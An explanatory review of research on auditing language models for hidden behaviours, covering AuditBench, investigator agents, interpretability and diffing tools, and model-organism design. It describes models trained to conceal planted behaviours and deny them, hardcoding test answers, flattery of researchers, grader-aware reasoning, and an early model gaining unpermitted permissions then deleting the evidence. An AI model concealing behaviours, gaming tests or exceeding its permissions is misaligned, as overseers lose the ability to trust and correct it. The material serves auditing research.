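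Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Example conversations.** A version of Claude followed an instruction to show the behaviour while another model played the user. This produced about 6,000 conversations per behaviour. Half came from scenarios written to bring out the behaviour or test its limits, and half began with ordinary user messages.
- **Synthetic documents.** Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 40,000 texts per behaviour about a fictional model called PRISM-4, which has the behaviour and denies it. During an audit, the system prompt tells the model that it is PRISM-4.

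To create data for training the audited model not to confess, they again instructed a version of Claude to show each behaviour, and had another model try to make it admit what it was doing. In the version that used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a filter scored each of Claude's replies from 1 to 10 for how much it confessed and rewrote those that scored 7 or more. The audited model trained on the cleaned conversations. The other version used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a model on replies labelled good or bad, with the cleaned replies as good examples and the confessions as bad ones. KTO reduced confessions further than SFT, presumably because the model also learned what to avoid.

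The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It could always chat with the audited model and set its system prompt, and in each test it received one extra tool. The main kinds were:

| Tool | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Prefilling | Replies that continue from an opening the agent wrote |
| User sampling | Messages the audited model writes in the user's place |
| Text completion | Continuations of plain text without chat formatting |
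| Honesty steering | Normal replies beside replies steered towards honesty |
| Sparse autoencoder | Descriptions of latents active on 50 fixed prompts |
| Activation oracle | Answers about activations on the same prompts |
| Logit lens | Tokens suggested by activations on the same prompts |

The first three are black-box tools, and each also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied scenarios at a time so the agent doesn't have to write every prompt itself.

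At the end of an investigation, the agent lists ten predictions. It succeeds if a grader decides that any of them describes the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, because an agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Each tool had 16 runs per model, or 896 across the benchmark.

### Scores on AuditBench

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone, 58.0% with the best scaffolded black-box tool, and between 40.2% and 46.9% with white-box tools. The white-box tools helped on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then trained with SFT not to confess. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, the agent did worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

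These scores measure particular versions of the white-box tools, and the version of the SAE tool was fairly weak. It took the 50 most active latents at each token, then used a language model to discard latents that seemed grammatical and tokens whose latents had no common theme. It did not compare the audited model with the original, although many latents would have been just as active before fine-tuning. It also did not use attribution, so it could list latents that had no effect on the model's answers. The ranking methods of Wang and colleagues and of Dupre la Tour and Mossing might therefore have done better, though they need things the agent didn't have, such as the original model or examples of the behaviour.

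The benchmark has other limits. Its main results all come from one original model, and a better agent might learn more from the same evidence. Karvonen and colleagues also say it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method strongly affects how readable a planted behaviour is.

### Why agents waste good evidence

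In one audit, the model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The SAE tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. These led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model showed a consistent bias.

Editions of the AuditBench paper report different results for the SAE. One gives 8 successes in 16 runs with the tool and 1 without it, while another gives 3 and 0. If the tool had no effect, a result at least as favourable as 8 against 1 would occur less than 1% of the time, but one at least as favourable as 3 against 0 would occur about 11% of the time, so the smaller result could easily be luck.

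Two other tools worked better on this model, even though the SAE had found relevant features. In the edition that reports 3 successes for SAEs, activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs and scaffolded user sampling in all 16.

In the second case, the model had learned to hardcode the answers to programming tests. One of the listed latents responded to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behaviour. The agent saw this latent but asked generic questions about puzzles and code. It never set a task that the model could pass only by cheating, so it missed the behaviour.

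Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool does well when researchers evaluate its output separately but fails to improve the agent's results. In one of these separate evaluations, a judge who already knows the planted behaviour decides whether each piece of output hints at that behaviour. If the behaviour is hardcoding tests, the judge can easily see how a latent for programming formats relates to it. The agent has to work out from the same latent which of many possible behaviours was planted, then think of a prompt that would confirm it.

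Agents also underuse good tools. They typically tried user sampling five to ten times and then went back to ordinary questions, even when told to use it often. With prefilling, they tended to write openings that the model would probably have produced anyway. Scaffolding partly corrects this by generating many varied inputs at once, which may explain part of the advantage of scaffolded black-box tools.

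A noisy tool can also distract an agent from methods that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents that received reports from Petri, a program that tests models in many scenarios, reliably found what the reports mentioned but missed behaviours that the chat-only agent usually found. This helps explain the losses on the hardest models, where the extra tools provided too little evidence to make up for the distraction.

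Black-box tools did much better than white-box tools on the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. Scaffolded user sampling, in which the audited model writes the user's message, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in all 16 on one trained on conversations. The audited model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew which condition to test.

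User sampling works here because the condition appears in the user's message, and the model can reproduce that kind of message from its training. A white-box tool that reads activations on fixed prompts is at a disadvantage if none of those prompts comes from an Anthropic researcher. Running the SAE or the oracle on the messages that user sampling produced would be a fairer test of what they can add.

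### Later tools and different editions

The introspection adapter, which makes a model describe its own training, has the highest score reported with the AuditBench agent. Shenoy and colleagues report a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But the 53% comes from an earlier edition of the benchmark's results. The best score in the current edition is 58.0%, which would reduce the adapter's lead to one percentage point, or about nine runs in 896. A fair comparison would still require testing both tools on the same versions of the models.

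A fault in the training data shows why the version matters. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an average of 11.2% of the KTO examples had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The affected models learned to finish a reply and then invent the user's next message. In a test designed to provoke this, the worst-affected model did it in 66.3% of replies before the correction and 0.6% afterwards. The researchers retrained all the affected models and repeated their experiments. The correction could account for some of the differences between editions, since half of the 56 models had KTO training.

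The adapter's successes were not confined to a few easy behaviours, which its average does not show. It produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. It works less well if the behaviour was present before the adapter's training began. In two test cases, 22% and 26% of answers described the planted behaviour when researchers added it afterwards, but only 8% and 10% did when the behaviour was already in the model from which they built the adapter. An auditor who has only the finished model would have to build the adapter from a model that already contains the behaviour.

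Rank truncation worked far better on models trained on documents than on those trained on conversations, where *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes its results as near baseline. Its average success rate across both kinds is about 60%, close to the adapter's, but an auditor who doesn't know how a behaviour arose can't tell which result to expect. Adversarial decoding did about as well overall and doesn't need the models' weights.

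These later tools also need different access from the ones in the original comparison. Rank truncation needs the original model's weights, and training the adapter takes hundreds of fine-tuned versions of that model. Limited-parameter fine-tuning, which trains a small part of a model on a suspected behaviour to see how readily it emerges, needs examples of that kind of behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports that the examples only need to be on a related topic, but it doesn't establish the method's error rates or compare it with other tools in a realistic audit.

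### When there is nothing to find

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the main score rewards an agent for always reporting one. In a test from *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditing model reads a sample of another model's answers without being given a list of candidate behaviours. It then either describes a hidden behaviour or concludes that there is none.

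On the untrained Llama 70B, which had no planted behaviour, the auditor correctly found no hidden behaviour in 49% of attempts under a system prompt about honesty and 53% under the PRISM-4 prompt. It rarely reached the right conclusion when the system prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal.

The test also included "students", models trained to imitate the planted models. When the auditor had three answers to direct questions, the description of the behaviour was at least partly right in 78% of attempts for the students but only 38% for the planted models. Imitation had made the behaviour easier to identify, even though the planted models had been trained not to confess. The gap narrowed when the auditor had more answers. An auditor might therefore learn more by training and questioning a copy of a suspicious model than by questioning the original, although this requires the ability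 to fine-tune another model.

False alarms also occur outside black-box auditing. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter often attributes behaviours from its own training set to models that lack them, and Taylor and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged benign models. When most of the audited models are benign, false reports can far outnumber true ones. For example, if 10 models each have a planted behaviour and 90 are benign, a tool that finds 59% of planted behaviours but also flags half of the benign models would give about 6 true reports and 45 false ones.

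### Comparing what two models write

In black-box model diffing, an auditor compares the answers of the original and fine-tuned models without looking inside either. Like the white-box versions, this filters out whatever the two models have in common, including most of the oddities that would distract someone auditing a single model.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of describing how two models' behaviour differs. Both start with the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first, a language model notes how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar notes, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. The second passes the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looks for latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. The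 SAE therefore describes only the text of the answers and gives no information about the internals of the models being compared.

To evaluate a hypothesis $h$, a judge examines $n$ new pairs of answers. It gives pair $i$ a score $J_i$ of 1 if the described behaviour is stronger in the predicted model, −1 if it is stronger in the other model, and 0 if it doesn't apply. The researchers calculate

$$\text{frequency}(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(h) = \frac{\#\{i : J_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : J_i \neq 0\}} .$$

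One test compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the trained model gives harmful advice applied to the pairs of answers for only about 17 of 500 new prompts, a frequency of 3.4%, but it was right every time. An auditor who ranked hypotheses by frequency might overlook it in favour of more common changes, such as the fall in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

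The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The SAE method tended to describe small details, such as certain connecting words in harmful advice, while the language model described the advice itself. The details can help check a change automatically, but the broader descriptions are closer to what an auditor needs to know.

Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. Their results instead described its answers as shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken. Kempf and colleagues checked the answers and found that the model had never expressed the assumption. Only a few of the 1,000 prompts gave it an opportunity to do so. Comparing the answers therefore could not have revealed the behaviour, although the model's activations might have.

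Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to avoid this dependence on fixed prompts. Its "diffing agents" write their own prompts, see up to five answers per prompt from each of the two models, and revise their hypotheses over at most ten rounds. The team instructs them to assume the models are identical until there is strong evidence otherwise, and reports a low rate of false findings when the models were identical.

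In tests with known answers, one model received a secret instruction that applied only under a certain condition. In one test, it had to avoid the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks, and an agent worked out both the rule and the condition. The agents were generally better at identifying what had changed in the model's behaviour than at identifying the condition that triggered the change.

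For subtler changes, comparing two models almost always worked better than auditing one. In one test, a model switched its usual indentation in Python code when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent that compared two models noticed that one indented by four spaces and the other by two, but missed the connection with animals. An agent that saw only one model reported that the model named nearly all the cats and dogs in its stories Barnaby. This was probably true but unrelated to the planted behaviour, and without a reference model the agent could not tell which oddities were new.

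The diffing agents also failed to find the Gemma model's assumption about its users. They reported instead that it wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to mention that it was an AI when giving safety advice. Google DeepMind's researchers argue that the test model caused this failure, because fine-tuning had changed much more than the intended behaviour and the agents reported real differences that were more noticeable.

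This defence is only partly convincing. It is unfair to call a true finding wrong because the researchers didn't plant it. But ordinary training also changes a model in many ways at once, and an auditor would still need to find the dangerous change among them. If conspicuous side effects can keep an agent from finding a planted behaviour, they could also keep it from finding a dangerous one in a real audit.

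### Naming a behaviour and finding its cause

One possible defence of white-box tools is that these audits measure the wrong thing. AuditBench gives full marks for a correct description even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers the behaviour or which features produce it. User sampling can reveal that a model flatters Anthropic researchers, but it doesn't identify a latent that a developer could monitor or ablate.

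There is good evidence that identifying a behaviour and explaining it are separate achievements. The introspection adapter revealed some habits of the model trained to please reward models, but never the aim behind them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* reports that auditors can identify a behaviour but miss its mechanism in their descriptions. The diffing agents often identified a change without its trigger. A tool could therefore do well on AuditBench but give little help in finding causes, and one that does badly might still be useful once someone else has found the behaviour.

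However, this argument doesn't apply when researchers present white-box tools as a way to discover unknown behaviours. Correctly describing the behaviour is a reasonable measure of success for that purpose, and the agent that saw a relevant programming latent still failed to do so. The argument also isn't evidence that these tools are better at finding causes. Karvonen and colleagues' test of changed prompts came closer to measuring causal understanding, and the tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript in that test.

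The auditing game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues comes closest to supporting the argument, because the teams had to explain the model's habits as well as notice them, and the team without access to the model's internals failed. However, that team also lacked the training data. In a more direct test, every auditor would know the planted behaviour and look for an internal feature whose removal stops it without damaging the model's other abilities. This test could use the existing AuditBench models, and auditors could not complete it with black-box tools alone.

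## From planted behaviours to models in use

A tool that finds a planted behaviour may be detecting a side effect of the training that planted it. If so, the tool could fail on a model that picked up the same behaviour by accident. To see how serious this problem is, researchers have planted the same behaviour in several ways and measured what else the training changed.

### One habit, seven training methods

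*The Model Organism Lottery* describes 61 model organisms built from two open models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism has one of three harmless habits: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, or mentioning submarines when discussing military topics. The researchers planted each habit with example conversations, with synthetic documents, or with DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They used each method with and without adding an equal amount of unrelated data. For a seventh version, they altered part of the preference data from the original post-training of OLMo 2, one of the two models, and repeated that stage. This last method is closer to how a developer might introduce a habit by accident.

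The researchers adjusted the training until nearly all the models trained to have the same habit showed it about equally often, but the habit was still much easier to read in some models than in others. Activation oracles and steering nearly always did worst or second worst on the model whose habit was built into the original post-training. No other training method made habits consistently easy or hard to read, and the ranking changed with the habit, the tool and the base model. Shuffling the training data changed the results much less than changing the training method did, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences between methods, although the researchers checked this only for the baking habit.

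Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make a habit harder to find, although the study of readable traces had suggested it would. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Copying a habit from one model to another had a larger effect. The researchers trained "students" from the other base model on the organisms' answers. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in students and 41.1% in organisms trained directly. One possible reason is that the data used to plant a habit has an unnatural style that leaves its own trace, whereas students are trained on answers that are ordinary apart from the habit. Students of the AuditBench models, by contrast, were easier to identify by questioning than the models they imitated.

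### What else the training changes

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check more than whether the behaviour is present. They compare each organism with the model it came from on three criteria:

- **Behaviour.** The organism should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- **Ability.** It should keep its general knowledge, measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, and its quality as a chat assistant, measured by MT-Bench.
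- **Naturalness.** Its written reasoning and its activations on unrelated text should not reveal that it has had special training.

To test the text, a judge sees reasoning about maths problems and guesses which of the two models wrote it. If the judge is right a fraction $d$ of the time, the naturalness score is $\min(2(1-d),\,1)$. Guessing at chance gives a score of 1, and an accuracy of 75% gives 0.5. The activations are tested with the activation difference lens, by counting how many of its tokens relate to the planted behaviour. All eleven of the earlier projects reviewed had measured the behaviour, but none had fully reported general chat ability.

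Wang, Bau and Wallace applied these tests to 19 of the OLMo organisms. For the baking habit, training on documents barely affected chat quality, but 23% to 25% of the lens's tokens related to baking. Training on conversations mixed with general data left no such tokens but lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.34 to 3.85. A tool that compares activations would therefore have an unrealistic advantage on the document-trained models, and the conversation-trained model poorly represents a capable assistant.

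With one tool, the logit lens, a habit was harder to find in a damaged model, though one might expect the opposite. When the researchers applied the lens to an organism's own activations, they found more tokens related to the habit in organisms that had kept more of their general ability. The rank correlation was +0.76 with MMLU, +0.61 with MT-Bench and +0.58 with the naturalness of the text.

This doesn't show that damage to a model makes a habit harder to detect. With so few models, the 95% interval for the largest correlation runs from 0.39 to 0.92. None of the measures predicted how well activation oracles performed, or how well the logit lens performed when applied to the difference between two models. Most of the correlation comes from the organisms trained with DPO, which had both higher ability and better logit-lens scores, and DPO might produce these two effects independently.

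The effect may also be too small to matter in practice. Among the submarine models, the logit lens gave related tokens a total probability of about 0.09% in the best case and 0.02% in the worst. A judge who already knew the habit picked out those tokens, but an auditor who didn't know it might miss them in either model.

### Hidden rules and unreliable explanations

A benchmark can also credit a tool with information that an auditor could have got by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it, but its rule might use only the brand and the price. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a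 third learned no explanation.

An investigator sees ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output on the same ten cases, and predicts the other 90. Let $D$ be the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that the best possible gain in accuracy from adding $W$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} .$$

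$I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the tool's output adds about the decision, given everything else the investigator has. If $I$ is 0.02, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the full rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. The table shows the investigator's average accuracy as a percentage.

| Added evidence | No explanation learned | True explanation learned | False explanation learned |
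|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Attribution graph | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The model's explanation was the most useful evidence when it was true, but a false explanation was worse than having no evidence. Among the white-box tools, only the two gradient methods helped consistently, and only by a few points. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

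Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variance in RelP's scores, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained, but only 2% of the variance in the logit lens's scores. Those depended mostly on which fact it was. The logit lens can therefore show that the model represents the car's brand, but it gives little evidence of whether the brand affects the decision.

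Wang, Bau and Wallace then retrained 80 of the car models with DPO, keeping each hidden rule the same. The released versions had kept 86% of the original model's chat quality and scored only 0.47 for natural text. Retraining recovered much of both losses. In one example, a released model that had learned to answer with a single word gave no explanation when prompted for one. This kind of damage also weakens the black-box method that white-box tools are supposed to beat.

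The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. Changes in the four ability and naturalness measures explained 25% of the variance in its improvement beyond what the depth of the rule explained, compared with 1% for ordinary gradients. In one model whose rule depended mainly on brand, "BMW" rose from an average rank of 23 to 8 in the logit lens's output on cases where being a BMW usually led to a "no". The investigator's accuracy rose from 56% to 76%.

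Comparing each model before and after retraining keeps its rule the same, whereas simply comparing different models would have been misleading. Across the 80 released models, predictions were more accurate for models with higher general ability, even when the investigator had no tool. Without a tool, the investigator sees only ten decisions, so the model's chat quality can't have helped it. The correlation probably arises because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage when researchers train them into a model. Once Wang, Bau and Wallace accounted for how well any single fact predicted the decisions, no correlation remained statistically significant.

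The same check showed that some *Pando* rules are simpler than intended. Of the 20 car models whose rules were supposed to use two facts, ten made decisions that one fact could reproduce on all 100 test cases. An investigator could lose marks for leaving out a fact that did not affect those models' decisions.

### Side effects that hide the planted trait

Damage from training may explain why Google DeepMind's diffing agents missed the Gemma model's assumption that its user is female. The agents instead reported that the model gave shorter answers, left out Markdown formatting even when explicitly asked for it, and answered logic puzzles without showing its working. The team checked several of these differences, and they seemed real. The team suspects that many model organisms are slightly "lobotomized" in this way, and suggests using diffing agents during training to find and limit the side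 effects.

Side effects can therefore bias a tool's score in either direction. A constant signal about baking makes a baking habit easier to find, while a general loss of formatting and detail gives the auditor changes to report that are more conspicuous than the habit. Neither a low score on a damaged organism nor a high score on one with obvious traces proves how the tool would perform on a healthy model.

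Researchers disagree about how common serious damage is. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) calls for more natural model organisms, and Wang, Bau and Wallace cite it as finding that many released ones have become worse at following instructions and less consistent in their preferences. A commenter on the post calls most of the evidence "quite weak" but agrees that training a reasoning model on answers with the reasoning left empty can damage it badly.

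How much realism matters also depends on what the organism is for. A comment on *Three types of model organism* distinguishes organisms built to resemble a real case from worst-case organisms, which only have to be at least as difficult as the real problem. A damaged model could still serve as a worst case, as long as the damage doesn't make the behaviour easier to find.

### Biased medical models

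To test their own advice, Wang, Bau and Wallace trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The training data included similar cases without the trigger, so that each model would learn to respond to the patient's group.

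Models trained with DPO kept 10 to 17 percentage points more of the original model's medical accuracy, depending on the bias, than models trained directly on the biased answers. But the DPO recipe included a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. The age-biased models gave the biased answer 63% of the time on average with this term and 17% without it. The advice to prefer DPO therefore applies to DPO combined with this term.

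Mixing in general chat data made the models' reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. One chat dataset contained many lists, and bullet points then appeared in 11.1% of the trained models' maths solutions, up from 1.5%. The activations had shown almost no trace of the training even before mixing, so there was little to remove.

Their last recommendation is to merge the trained model with the original by averaging their weights:

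$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{tuned}} .$$

With low-rank adaptation, where $W_{\text{tuned}} = W_0 + c\,BA$, this multiplies the learned correction by $q$. In one age-biased model, reducing $q$ from 1 to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same, but at 0.6 or lower the rate fell below the 60% the researchers required.

Merged models had the best average scores for ability and naturalness, but they beat DPO alone by only 0.003 to 0.012 on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable from the original model. Some gain is almost guaranteed, because merging moves the weights towards the original and the scores measure closeness to it. Closeness is also an imperfect measure of realism, since ordinary post-training can change a model a great deal. Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge that their criteria are only proxies and that developers could over-optimise for them.

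An investigator agent then audited the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. When asked to reason step by step, the race-biased models openly relied on the patient's race in 79% of their biased answers, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. Black-box audits were also most successful on race and least successful on age, so the agent seems to have found biases that were already visible in the models' reasoning.

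White-box tools followed the same pattern. The agent could use honesty steering, sparse autoencoder latents or the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers transform an activation. All three improved its results on the race bias. On the age bias, which was the best hidden, honesty steering lowered its average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. In one case, a steered model invented a lithium prescription, and the agent then investigated a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

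These models also show that no simple correction for damage will work. The Jacobian lens showed more bias-related tokens in race-biased models that had kept more medical accuracy (correlation +0.49), but fewer in gender-biased and age-biased models with better chat quality (correlations −0.40 and −0.49).

### Evidence from developers' own models

For a model in use, nobody has a list of planted behaviours to check a finding against. Google DeepMind ran its diffing agents 50 times on pairs of Gemini models and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting findings for each pair. In one pair, a model often added crisis-line numbers when it refused requests about weapons, while the other did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. In another pair, one model kept naming the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne.

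The team reports that the findings held up in spot checks. Outsiders with access to the models can check the findings themselves by sending more prompts. But a black-box comparison can't identify the internal features behind a difference in behaviour.

Anthropic uses evidence from a model's internals when it audits the model before release. Bazzani and Mossing describe two cases involving natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into written descriptions.

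In the first case, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader. Neither the prompts nor the model's output had mentioned grading, so an auditor who read only the transcripts would have had little reason to suspect this. If the descriptions are right, this kind of discovery would justify the effort of reading activations.

However, the verbalizer might mention a grader because the prompt looks typical of training, whether or not the audited model represented one. Bazzani and Mossing mention no causal check in their brief account. One could suppress the supposed representation of a grader and see whether the audited model's answers change.

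In the second case, the suspicious behaviour was visible from the start. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain permissions it had not been given, then removed the evidence. The NLA's descriptions added a claim about the model's purpose, presenting the removal as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the method as deliberately made to look innocent.

That claim is plausible, but deleting evidence already suggests concealment, so the NLA's description could simply restate what the actions imply. Bazzani and Mossing report no causal check here either. It would help to compare a case in which the model deletes similar files for a harmless reason. If the NLA also described that as hiding something, its description of the original case would be much weaker evidence of concealment.

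Bazzani and Mossing do not mention outside confirmation of either finding. Their account is not independent, since Mossing works at Anthropic and Bazzani did the research in its fellowship programme. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis unless Anthropic gives them access to Claude's activations, which are not public.

The Russian replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 are a more useful example of internal evidence in practice, because researchers could inspect the faulty training data without relying on the NLA. OpenAI's steering tests on the toxic persona latent gave stronger causal evidence than any of these cases, but OpenAI ran them on versions of GPT-4o that it had deliberately trained to misbehave.
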